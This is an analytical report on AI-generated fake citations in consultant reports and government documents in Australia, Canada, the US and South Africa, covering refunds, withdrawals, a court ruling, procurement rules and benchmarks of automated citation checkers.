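In July 2026 a federal judge rebuked a filing in the name of the acting attorney general because it cited a non-existent case. Raw Story's *Todd Blanche reamed by Trump judge after using AI* (2026) reports that the judge thought AI had probably written the filing and left open the possibility of sanctions. The North Carolina memo applied to a single office, so this filing does not show whether the memo's checks worked there. But the rebuke came four months after that office's lawyer lost his job, a case the legal press had covered widely.

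## Deloitte's reports for Australia and for Newfoundland and Labrador

In 2025, Australia and the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador each had to deal with invented citations in a report from Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms. A judge can fine a lawyer who files an invented citation, but a government that finds one in a consultant's report usually has only the remedies in its contract. Australia got back about 22% of the fee. Newfoundland and Labrador was still considering compensation in March 2026.

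### What Australia bought

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated system that penalises welfare recipients who do not meet requirements such as looking for work. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to check whether the system's code followed the law and the department's policy. CFO Dive reported that the contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance in June 2025 and a longer Final Report on 4 July.

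DEWR staff found faulty links in the footnotes before the report was final. Emails that DEWR released under freedom of information law (*Documents Released Under FOI*) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" on 1 July. Three links led to missing pages, and several others had stray spaces in the address. Testing every link would not have exposed the invented academic works, because those references had no links.

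On 22 August a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* asked DEWR about four references that a welfare academic had questioned. Two were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists. The report cited one of them six times, with page numbers each time. The third was an article attributed to Carolyn Adams, which the journalist could not find. The fourth was a real article by Terry Carney with the wrong title.

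Deloitte replied that evening that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later the journalist asked about a passage on *Amato v Commonwealth*, a challenge to a welfare debt. Deloitte had quoted "Justice Davis" on the government's burden of proof, citing paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge's name is Davies, and her orders contain neither the quoted words nor a paragraph 25 or 26. The case number in the report belonged to an unrelated migration case. Deloitte later corrected its summary of *Amato* in the body of the report, so the errors had not been limited to the footnotes and reference list.

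DEWR staff then checked the references one by one. They could not find six other academic papers, although a failed search does not prove that a paper is invented. They noticed that Deloitte had given an Ombudsman's report the wrong number in some footnotes but missed the same mistake in two others.

### The AI tool that Deloitte disclosed

Deloitte used AI for two purposes, and DEWR had agreed to only one of them. The firm explained both in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, which oversees government purchasing. According to the letter, included in the department's *FOI 25-26/084*, DEWR had approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of *Amato* and to "complete and format citations". The team gave the AI its source list and draft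 citations and asked it to complete the citations according to a style guide. Deloitte confirmed that this had caused the errors.

The lawyers in *Concord* had also treated citation formatting as a clerical task. Deloitte wrote that it had trained its staff to check AI output against the sources, and that they had reviewed this output but caught only some of the errors. In October, its Australian chief executive apologised to DEWR and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte (2025)).

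Deloitte had also told the Department of Finance that DEWR knew the cause of the errors. DEWR's deputy secretary objected on 8 September that nobody at Deloitte had told DEWR about the role of AI. Her letter, published in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*, asked the firm to correct the record and repay its final instalment of A$97,587.11. She noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

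The corrected report is dated 26 September, and DEWR published it on 3 October. According to its covering letter, Deloitte added a description of the AI tool it had used for the code analysis. DEWR had approved this tool, and Deloitte had not blamed it for the false references. The letter lists no additions about MyAssist or the use of ChatGPT for citations. From that disclosure alone, readers could learn that Deloitte had used AI but not how the errors arose.

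### The invented studies in Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian report came out first, in May 2025. The province paid nearly C$1.6 million for the 526-page plan for staffing its health system, which was short of nurses and doctors. On 22 November, The Independent reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* that the plan had at least four citations to studies that do not exist or that the news site could not find.

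Deloitte used two of the citations to support claims about costs. It cited a study of a retention programme for rural nurses for the claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor named as one of the study's authors, said her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for it. Deloitte also called local recruitment "typically the most cost-effective strategy". Gail Tomblin Murphy, named as an author of the study cited for that claim, said the study does not exist and that she had worked with only three of her six listed co-authors.

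A third citation concerned stress among respiratory therapists during the pandemic. Deloitte's link led to an article on another subject. The journal's owner later confirmed that the journal had never published the cited study, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*.

The references named real researchers who work on related subjects, which made them more believable but also meant that a reporter could disprove them by asking the researchers. Four days after the story appeared, Deloitte said AI "was not used to write the report" but had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". As in Australia, the firm admitted using AI for citations, but this time it gave less detail about how the errors arose.

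The province first asked Deloitte to review the whole report. Two days after the story, the premier's office said it had ordered a review of what guidelines the government needed, although it had recently told The Independent that reviewing its AI policies was not a priority.

### Can the findings stand without their sources?

Deloitte said in both countries that its findings and recommendations still stood. A DEWR spokesman agreed that "the substance of the independent review is retained", according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), a copy of a newspaper article. But the academic who had raised the alarm argued that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed method that Deloitte had not disclosed at first.

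Whether a finding is still reliable depends on the evidence behind it. Much of the Australian review drew on the system's code, internal documents and interviews, and the fabricated citations do not make that evidence less reliable. Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* notes that the Commonwealth Ombudsman had independently found that government agencies unlawfully cancelled people's payments under the system. The Ombudsman's finding supports the case for reform, but not necessarily Deloitte's recommendations.

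Other claims depended directly on the false references:

| Claim | What Deloitte cited | Does the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A judge described the burden of proof for welfare debts in certain words (Australia) | An invented quotation | No, although the legal point may have other support |
| The system needs a modular design (Australia) | Carney's article under a false title | Possibly, on Deloitte's own reasoning |
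| Paying staff to stay saves money (Newfoundland and Labrador) | A non-existent study | It needs new evidence |
| Local recruitment is usually cheapest (Newfoundland and Labrador) | A non-existent study | It needs new evidence |
| The pandemic put respiratory therapists under more stress (Newfoundland and Labrador) | A non-existent study | Probably, since it is uncontroversial |

The two claims about money are the most worrying because they could affect how the province spends its health budget. They may be true, but a government that pays for research needs to know whether anyone has tested them in comparable conditions and how large the savings were. The invented studies made it seem that researchers had already done this.

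The journalist pointed out to Deloitte that Carney's article argues against some of the rigid rules that Deloitte's design might serve. Deloitte called this reading "misguided", because a modular system could allow more human judgment in complicated cases. That is a reasonable argument for the design, but it is Deloitte's own and not a finding by Carney. Correcting the title made the article easy to find, but did not settle whether it supported the recommendation.

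### What the replacement references show

Deloitte's list of corrections helps test its explanation. If the AI had merely garbled real references, the originals should resemble the false ones. The correct Carney article closely matches the false one, with the same author, journal, year and issue. The replacement for the Crawford book is a partial match. It is a chapter that Crawford wrote with two colleagues, in a 2021 book from the same publisher.

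Deloitte seems to have found a substitute for the Adams reference rather than recovered a garbled original. It had cited a 2012 article in the *University of New South Wales Law Journal* about lessons from the social security system. It replaced this with a 2014 article by the same author, in another journal, about the office that oversees privacy and freedom of information. Deloitte introduced the new reference with "Cf" ("compare"), which does not indicate direct support, and added a second article by different authors. The source list that Deloitte said it had given the AI could show which explanation is right.

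Karp reported in the *Australian Financial Review* that the corrected version contained new citation errors. Two academics whose work Deloitte now cited doubted that it was relevant to welfare compliance. DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

Both governments had asked Deloitte to decide whether its own conclusions still held. In Australia, the firm's chief risk officer directed what it called an "independent review". A firm that has already said its findings stand has an obvious interest in reaching the same answer again. A better test would be for someone else to remove every claim that depends on a false source and see which recommendations still have support. In *Kohls*, the judge excluded an expert's entire declaration rather than try to separate the good parts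 from the bad. DEWR's decision to keep the corrected report is defensible for the findings about code but less so for the parts that relied on academic research.

### A third report without a consultant

False references had already turned up in another Newfoundland and Labrador policy document, the Education Accord, a ten-year plan for schools. Radio-Canada reported them in September 2025, according to CTV News' *NL government pledges strict review on AI use*. Radio-Canada found 15 citations to nonexistent works, according to a summary in Ground News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations* (2025).

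A team set up by the government prepared this plan, so the province had no consulting firm to ask for a refund. Deloitte admitted using AI for the health plan, but the use of AI in this plan is only inferred. Tony Wakeham, who was about to become premier, called the errors "embarrassing" and promised to review the plan with its writers. Rules for contractors do not cover what a government writes itself, such as the US health department's documents and South Africa's draft AI policy.

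### What a contract can do about false references

Refunds are the simplest remedy. In Australia, Deloitte's final payment depended on its report meeting professional standards, and DEWR used this condition to demand that instalment back. The size of the refund therefore reflected the payment schedule rather than the damage, and Deloitte kept more than three-quarters of its fee. The Australian Greens, who were critical of the deal, called this inadequate in *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). But a full refund would have been hard to justify if the code analysis was sound, since that was the main thing DEWR had bought.

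A client can also demand a warranty, a promise about the quality of the work that lets the client bring a claim if it proves false. *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026), a presentation by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, includes an example that requires a report to be free from fabricated sources "regardless of how they are produced". Like Florida's rule on court filings, this wording has the advantage that nobody has to prove an AI system produced the fabrication. By contrast, Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) said the firm believed its statements were accurate but gave no warranty of completeness.

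Even a strong warranty may be worth little if the contract caps the consultant's liability. HWL Ebsworth points out that many contracts tie the cap to the fees paid, on the assumption that the possible harm is about as large as the fees. A false claim in a staffing plan could cost a health system much more than C$1.6 million.

Disclosure clauses require a supplier to say how it will use AI or to get permission first. Australian agencies had access to model clauses of this kind by April 2025, three months before Deloitte's Final Report (Australian Government Solicitor, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses*, 2025). One requires a supplier to get written approval before using an AI system (Mallesons, *The DTA's model AI clauses*). But the clauses came out after DEWR had signed its contract, and the government designed them mainly for buying digital services. The Canadian contract, from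 2023, did not mention AI.

Finally, a government can stop giving a supplier work. The threat of this could matter more than a refund to a firm whose public contracts bring in many times the price of one report. Australia had already done this in August 2024, when its Department of Finance suspended the research company McNair from a panel of approved suppliers after misconduct by an employee. It lifted the suspension a year later. In June 2026 the department stopped KPMG, another large consulting firm, from bidding for new contracts until 30 September. Michael West Media's *Federal government warns consultancies on standards* (2026) attributes this to concerns about the firm's ethics and treatment of a whistleblower, not to AI.

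Officials were reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). They also asked other departments about the firm's work for them.

### How the two governments changed their rules

Both governments changed their purchasing rules within a few months. The Australian dates below come from the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) and the timetable in the Australian Government's *Appendix A*. The Newfoundland and Labrador dates come from the minister responsible, interviewed in The Canadian Press's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026).

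| Government | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Officials must consider a supplier's ethical conduct when choosing whom to hire | 17 November 2025 |
| Australia | Suppliers on two large panels must declare any planned use of AI | Due by the end of 2025 |
| Australia | Standard contracts will include clauses on responsibility for AI use | Planned for early 2026 |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | Bidders must say whether and how they will use AI, and the province can refuse, change or audit that use | Began in December 2025 |

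The change to Australia's panels is the most detailed. According to a notice in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/174*, an agency can now either forbid AI or allow it on conditions. A supplier with permission must keep to the approved tools, check the quality of their output and keep detailed records.

In 2025, the records could have shown which sources Deloitte gave the AI and what the AI returned. The requirement to check output is weaker than it sounds, because the Department of Finance's notice does not say what a check must include. Deloitte told the department that Deloitte's own staff had already reviewed the output. A clearer rule would require someone to open every cited source and confirm that it supports the claim. The new declarations also depend on suppliers realising that small tasks count. A consultant who thinks of citation formatting as publishing work might declare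 an AI tool for data analysis and forget the one that completes the footnotes.

Newfoundland and Labrador's power to audit could help catch false references, but only if the province uses it before a problem becomes public. In both countries, officials began checking after outsiders discovered the false references. DEWR's staff then looked up the references in both Deloitte documents, so an agency could do the same before it accepts a report and makes the final payment. This would take some staff time, but it would protect the agency whether the error came from AI or a person.

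Australia's system for reporting supplier misconduct may also miss cases like this. Standard contracts require suppliers to report "significant events", including matters that could harm the government's reputation. Deloitte argued that its errors did not qualify. Six days later, DEWR told the firm that the errors created a reputational risk for the department. The government's first three reports on breaches of its supplier code listed none, but these reports cover only consultancy contracts worth at least A$2 million, more than four times the price of Deloitte's review.

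### Whether Deloitte repeated the mistake

Headlines in November 2025 presented the Canadian report as Deloitte's second scandal in two months, which could suggest that the firm had ignored the first. The dates show otherwise:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Newfoundland and Labrador publishes the health plan |
| 4 July 2025 | Deloitte completes its Australian report |
| 22 August 2025 | The press raises the Australian errors |
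| 3 October 2025 | Australia publishes the corrected report |
| 22 November 2025 | The Independent reveals the Canadian errors |

Deloitte had finished the Canadian plan more than two months before anyone publicly questioned the Australian report, so the Canadian errors can't show whether the refund or the bad publicity deterred the firm. But the problem went beyond one careless team. Two of Deloitte's legally separate national firms independently used AI to help with citations and delivered the results without adequate checks.

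Deloitte can fairly be criticised for what happened between August and November. The Australian case gave the firm a strong reason to check its other recent reports for similar errors, especially expensive ones that governments were using. Yet the false Canadian citations stayed online until a small news site found them. The firm can also be criticised for the new errors in the corrected Australian report, although Karp does not describe them as fabricated.

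In 2025, KPMG published a paper on the benefits of AI that had a similar problem. Moon (2026), in *A report on the benefits of AI*, reported that an investigation found the paper was full of AI hallucinations. Because the paper came out in the same year as the Deloitte scandals, it is better evidence of how common the problem was among consultants than of whether they learned from Deloitte's experience.

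Reports that consultants finished after October 2025 would be a better test. One candidate is Deloitte's review of nurse staffing for Newfoundland and Labrador. The province hired the firm in June 2025, before either scandal, but expected the results in spring 2026, by which time Deloitte had good reason to check its references.

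## The US health department's documents and South Africa's draft AI policy

A government department that finds false references in a document it wrote itself can correct the text, withdraw it, discipline staff or defend it in court, but it has no consultant to ask for a refund. In May 2025, a children's health report cited invented studies. The secretary of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had led the work on it. In June 2026, HHS again cited invented studies, this time in notices about grants for preventing teenage pregnancy, and a federal judge blocked the policy behind the notices. South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy in April 2026 because it contained invented references. The claim that AI produced the false references is an inference in all three cases.

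### The children's health report of 2025

On 22 May 2025, a presidential commission under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on the causes of chronic illness in children. It had 522 footnotes. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited studies did not exist.

The reporters had looked up the studies and contacted the researchers named as authors. One reference listed Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, as first author of a study of adolescents' mental health. Keyes said she had not written it, and the journal issue cited contained no such study. Some of the real sources did not support the commission's claims. For example, the commission had cited a review of antidepressants in an argument about psychotherapy, which the review did not cover.

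The Washington Post then found that some web addresses in the footnotes contained a marker that OpenAI's software attaches to citations. The marker is good evidence that somebody used an OpenAI tool to collect sources. The tool probably also invented the seven studies, but the marker does not prove this. OrthoAtlanta's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*, a copy of a news agency story, also credits the Post with showing that the report relied partly on unverifiable references.

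The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", and HHS maintained that the report's substance was unaffected. The administration replaced the invented references in the online version. A formatting error can explain a wrong page number or a broken link, but not a study that its supposed author never wrote. Describing the problem as one of presentation also gave staff little reason to change how they checked references.

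### Seven articles on "body literacy"

Congress created the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program in 2010 and gave it $101 million for 2026. By law, three-quarters of the grant money, called Tier 1, must go to copying programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. The other quarter, Tier 2, pays for testing new ones.

On 23 June 2026, HHS invited applications on new terms, which required applicants in both tiers to teach abstinence and "body literacy", defined by HHS as knowing how a healthy body works. Three days later it cancelled 53 of the 67 existing grants, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026). It planned to spend the money on projects that met the new terms.

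Two counties, a Planned Parenthood organisation and a sex education group sued on 14 July. One of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up the seven journal articles that HHS had cited in the notices. Two did not exist. For three others, the named author had published a similarly titled article in a different journal. Nobody challenged the remaining two.

Correcting the journal names would not have been enough to fix the three misattributed citations. Public Citizen's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026), the plaintiffs' main brief, compares what HHS claimed with what the real articles cover. HHS had cited one article for a point about "adolescent sexual decision-making", but it analysed sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners. HHS had cited another, a review of family planning methods based on tracking fertility, for the claim that girls who learn body literacy are more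 likely to remain abstinent.

In Australia, Deloitte gave the wrong title for Carney's article, but the real article arguably helped its case. Finding the real articles behind HHS's citations made the department's case look worse. Checking whether the cited articles existed would have exposed the two invented ones, and searching by title and journal would have raised doubts about the other three. But someone had to read those three to learn that correcting the journal names would not fix the argument.

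### How the false references affected the ruling

The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to explain their decisions. A court can set a decision aside as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Judges applying this test defer to the agency and may not reject a policy just because a different one would be better.

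In a *Memorandum Opinion* issued on 19 August 2026 in *Hennepin County v. HHS*, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that HHS could form its own views on teenage pregnancy. But he found that its new policy was probably unlawful because HHS had not justified it. On body literacy, he found it remarkable that HHS had cited studies that seemed either not to exist or to be irrelevant to its claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

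The plaintiffs had asked Cooper only to infer AI use from the number and kind of errors. He did not decide whether anyone had used AI, and he did not need to, because a study that does not exist cannot support a policy, whether a chatbot or an official invented it.

Cooper would very likely have ruled the same way if all seven references had been genuine. The false references take up a single sentence in his discussion of the merits. He also thought that HHS had left key terms undefined, such as "normalizes" in its ban on content that normalizes teenage sex. In his view, it had not addressed evidence that abstinence-only teaching is generally ineffective, and it had cut projects from five years to two without explaining why it no longer thought a short period inadequate.

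Genuine articles could have helped HHS more with Tier 2 than with Tier 1. Tier 1 requires a programme that has already worked, and HHS had acknowledged a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". A few articles on related subjects could not have met that requirement. Tier 2 exists to test unproven ideas, so a real study suggesting that body literacy might reduce pregnancies would have given HHS a reason to try it. HHS would still have needed to explain why every Tier 2 project had to use that approach.

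The plaintiffs raised the false references on 15 July, and HHS's *Defendants' Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) followed nine days later. In its argument on the merits, the department asked for deference and said that a full discussion was impossible at such speed, but it did not mention the references. To show that it had explained its priorities, it cited pages 5 to 12 of the Tier 1 notice, which include the two pages with the disputed references. Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026) noted that HHS had not defended them.

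Finding better studies at that stage might not have helped HHS much. A court reviewing an agency's decision considers the reasons the agency gave at the time, not ones its lawyers supply afterwards. Cooper applied this rule when the government's lawyer tried to soften the new terms at the hearing by saying that not all teaching had to address abstinence or body literacy. The same rule would make it hard to substitute new references during a lawsuit, so an agency would normally have to reconsider the policy and reissue it with its real evidence.

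Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) argues that the false references were not random carelessness, because they appeared exactly where the law demanded evidence and none was available. HHS did have a recent reason to add evidence. In October 2025, another judge had struck down an earlier notice with some of the same restrictions, partly because HHS had not given a reasoned explanation for them. But HHS cited only seven articles in the new notices, so the errors could hardly have appeared anywhere else. The pattern also has an innocent explanation, since language models often produce false references when asked for studies on a subject that has almost none.

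### What the judge ordered

Cooper granted a preliminary injunction that bars HHS from carrying out the 2026 policy, including through the June notices, until he decides the case (Cooper, 2026, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). HHS can still award grants, and Cooper suggested that it reissue the notices under its earlier guidelines.

The judge did not restore the cancelled grants. Claims for money under a government contract usually belong in a separate court, the Court of Federal Claims, and it was unclear whether these grants counted as contracts. He also worried that HHS might never recover the money if he ordered it to pay and a higher court disagreed. The headline of HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) is misleading because the injunction protected the grantees' chance to compete for new money, not the grants they had lost.

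The ruling came late for some of them. The Planned Parenthood organisation had laid off ten people by 20 July. King County, in Washington state, had stopped enrolling participants in a study of a programme for young men in the legal or child welfare systems. A month before any judge ruled on the evidence behind HHS's policy, the county had also applied for a new grant with an abstinence-only programme, to try to meet HHS's terms while challenging them in court.

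On 2 September, the plaintiffs asked the court to make HHS hold the unspent money, probably because it could lapse when the federal financial year ended on 30 September. HHS opposed the request on 11 September and the plaintiffs replied on 16 September, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings (2026). The list included no appeal up to that date.

### South Africa withdraws its draft AI policy

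South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in late March and early April 2026, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026). The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published it on 10 April and gave the public two months to comment.

Reporters at the news outlet News24 found the problem. Their 25 April article, "Govt used fake, made-up research for SA's AI policy", is listed in the references of *Call for comments on and withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft the next day in a statement on X, according to Fasken's *The hallucinatory irony of it all* (2026).

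The department confirmed the fake citations only after News24 had raised them, although Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* attributes the discovery to the department's internal checks. The draft had gone through the department and the cabinet before anyone outside government looked up the references.

Malatsi referred to "various fictitious sources" in his statement. The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026) that at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. This figure doesn't cover non-academic references. It also excludes real sources that fail to support the draft, which take much longer to find.

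In Malatsi's account, nobody in the department publicly admitted to using AI. He said the "most plausible explanation" was that AI-generated citations had been included without proper checks, according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). He also rejected the excuse HHS and the White House had used in 2025, saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the credibility of the whole draft.

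Bulletin's *Minister Malatsi withdraws AI policy over fake references scandal* reports that Malatsi promised "consequence management", a term South African officials use for holding staff to account. The term covers anything from a warning to dismissal, so the promise alone does not show that anyone was disciplined. ITWeb (2026) reports that a notice in the Government Gazette of 12 June officially withdrew the entire draft, two days after the comment period would have ended.

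Withdrawing the whole draft over perhaps a tenth of its academic references was defensible. Much of an AI policy consists of choices about institutions and priorities that no study can settle, but the public could not tell which proposals rested on real research. People would have spent weeks commenting on a text that the department already knew it had to check and revise. Withdrawing the draft at that stage also caused fairly little disruption, because no company or agency yet had to follow the policy.

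### Other official documents

By June 2026, Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, could list five cases in which AI-generated text or citations had embarrassed governments. Some of the best documented cases outside South Africa and HHS are:

- **Alaska's education department (2024):** A draft policy on mobile phones in schools cited studies that did not exist. The state's education commissioner admitted using AI for the draft, and some of the false references reached the board that voted on it.
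- **Tromsø, Norway (2025):** The municipality admitted using AI in a report on closing schools, after journalists found that most of its sources did not exist. It halted the process.
- **West Midlands Police, England (2025–26):** The force supported a ban on visiting Israeli football fans with a reference to an earlier match that had never taken place. The chief constable first denied that AI was responsible, then admitted that Microsoft Copilot had supplied the error. He retired in January 2026.

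The police case involved an invented match rather than an invented source, but officers could have caught the error with the same kind of check, by looking up the match in any fixture list. The case also had the most serious personal consequence of the three, although the chief constable faced criticism over much more than the false match.

### Correction, withdrawal, discipline and judicial review

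The three main cases differ in how quickly the false references were found and what the governments did next. The shares below include only references to works that do not exist.

| Document | Invented references | Time from publication to exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US children's health report | 7 of 522 footnotes, about 1% | 7 days | Administration replaced the references |
| US grant notices | 2 of 7 articles, 29% | 22 days | Court blocked the policy after 57 days |
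| South Africa's draft AI policy | At least 10% of academic references | 15 days | Minister withdrew the draft the next day |

Correction is the fastest response for a government, and it makes sense when the rest of the document is sound. The children's health report had the strongest case for it, since only about 1% of its footnotes cited fabricated sources. But readers need to know which claims lost their sources, and whether the new sources support those claims or merely resemble the old references. This is hard to check when the government publishes a new file without a list of changes. Deloitte's covering letter for its Australian report at least listed the changes.

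Withdrawing a document protects readers better, but the government has to be willing to give it up. Malatsi had little to lose by withdrawing a draft. HHS had already cancelled grants and invited applications on the new terms, so it defended its notices because withdrawing them would have meant abandoning a policy it wanted.

Judicial review works even when the government does not want to back down, and it is the only one of these responses in which an independent person decides whether a policy is justified without its false sources. Deloitte and HHS had both vouched for their own conclusions, but Cooper asked whether HHS had given any adequate reason for its new terms and found that it probably had not.

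Few false references can get that far. HHS argued that the notices were not final decisions, because it had not yet chosen any grantees, and that organisations which had not applied could not complain about the terms. Cooper disagreed on both points. The notices were final because they disqualified anyone who would not meet the new terms, and the three former grantees had lost the chance to compete on an equal footing. The children's health report disqualified nobody and awarded no money, so a challenge to it would probably have failed at the start. South African courts apply their own law, but a challenge to a draft still open for comment would be unlikely to succeed there too.

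Even a successful case does not lead to punishment. Rule 11 covers documents filed in court, not the studies an agency cites in a grant notice. Cooper's order imposed no fine and did not require HHS to explain who had compiled the references or how. The department could discipline staff instead, but only if it first finds out what happened. Punishing a junior official who pasted in a chatbot's references would do little if senior staff had approved the document without asking whether anyone had opened the sources.

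HHS is the clearest example of a government department facing the same problem twice, although the people who compiled the two sets of references may have had no connection to each other. Nobody has publicly identified them, and the 2025 report came from a commission that included other departments. But Kennedy led both the commission and the department, and the first episode received wide coverage, so HHS had clear notice that it needed to check its references. The office that wrote the grant notices would have known what to look for if there had been a public account of how the invented studies got into the 2025 report.

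## Checking citations by machine before or at filing

HHS could have found the two invented articles in its grant notices by searching for their titles. Software can search for every source a document cites within minutes, and some tools check citations to US court cases for free. Software is much less reliable at judging whether a real source supports a claim. In published tests, even the best systems missed many citations that didn't support the claim or wrongly flagged many sound ones.

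### An existence check, step by step

In *Citation Lookup API* (2024), Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs the CourtListener database, announced a free service that looks up every citation in a block of text. The database then held nearly ten million citations. It now holds more than 18 million, according to the service's manual, *Citation Lookup and Verification API*.

A checker that only confirms that a case exists at the cited location would approve the false citation from the Princeton experiment, *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348. A program called Eyecite scans the text for a volume, a reporter and a page number, and extracts "995 F.2d 348". The service then searches the database for a case at that location. It should find one, because *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* starts on that page. To catch the error, the user or another program still has to compare the two case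 names, which have nothing in common.

The comparison needs to allow for differences in how names are written. A brief may call a party "FOP Lodge No. 89" where CourtListener has "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89". Requiring an exact match would flag this genuine citation, but a very loose comparison could let a false name through.

| Lookup result | Example from the manual | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
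| Found | 576 U.S. 644 | A case exists there, but its name may differ from the one cited |
| Not found | 1 U.S. 200 | The citation is invented or mistyped, or the database lacks the case |
| Unknown reporter | 33 Umbrella 422 | The service knows no series of law reports with that name |
| Several matches | 1 H. 150 | "H." could mean reports from Ohio or Hawaii, so a person must choose |

"Not found" is the hardest result to interpret. Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT existed. CourtListener could not find 2,854 of them, about 10%, mostly because those citations used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. At that rate, if misses were independent, a brief with twenty genuine citations would have an 88% chance of containing at least one that CourtListener couldn't find.

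Legal databases can also contain fake cases. Judge Castel attached the text of the invented *Varghese* decision to his order in *Mata*, and UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis both initially copied it in full. They removed the searchable text within days. Both services have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real case with the same citation, the same mistake a checker makes by looking up a citation without confirming that it belongs to the named case.

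### Why a support check is harder

Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that looking up a citation can expose invented cases and mismatched names, but checking pages, quotations and rulings requires the text of the decision. A usable text can be hard to get.

In one of the Princeton tests, GPT-5 checked a genuine brief that cited *Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608–09, for two short quotations. It looked up page 608 and found nothing, because the decision starts on page 599. It then found the case under the right page, downloaded it and confirmed both quotations. But the downloaded text had no page numbers, and at step 28 of the 30 allowed, the model was still searching the web for a copy that did. It approved the case and the quotations but left the page citation unresolved.

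Even when a checker has the right text, it must distinguish a passage on the same subject from one that supports the argument. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a real filing that quoted *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* on a lawyer's "nondelegable" duty to supervise. The case exists, the citation is accurate and the subject fits, but the quoted words do not appear in the decision.

### The Princeton benchmark

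Liu and colleagues built a test of 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which contained an error. They took 1,000 excerpts from the old appeal briefs and inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 excerpts were statements by language models about what real cases had decided, and 258 were wrong.

The researchers ran five models on 390 of the excerpts, with and without search tools. With the tools, a model could look up citations, search the web and read decisions, taking up to 30 steps per excerpt. GPT-5 took 15.3 steps on average. At that rate, a brief with 60 citations would need roughly 265 steps.

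The unit of scoring was a passage of text. A model had to copy out each false part of an excerpt, such as a citation, a quotation or a description of a ruling. Recall is the share of false passages that the model found, and precision is the share of its flagged passages that were really false. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5 with search had a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. These figures imply a precision of about 41% (0.55 × 0.844 / (2 × 0.844 − 0.55)), so roughly 59 of every 100 passages it flagged had nothing wrong with them.

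| Model | Recall without search | Recall with search | Precision without search | Precision with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 66.9% | 25.3% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31.5% | 65.0% | 45.9% | 28.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30.7% | 55.1% | 14.9% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% | 41.1% | 14.6% | 12.0% |

Search raised every model's recall but lowered the precision of three, partly because weaker models often treated a failed lookup as proof that a citation was fake. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the genuine citations that CourtListener could not find, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5.

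Recall also varied greatly with the type of error:

| Type of error | GPT-5 with search | Gemini 2.5 Flash with search |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 100% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 60.3% |

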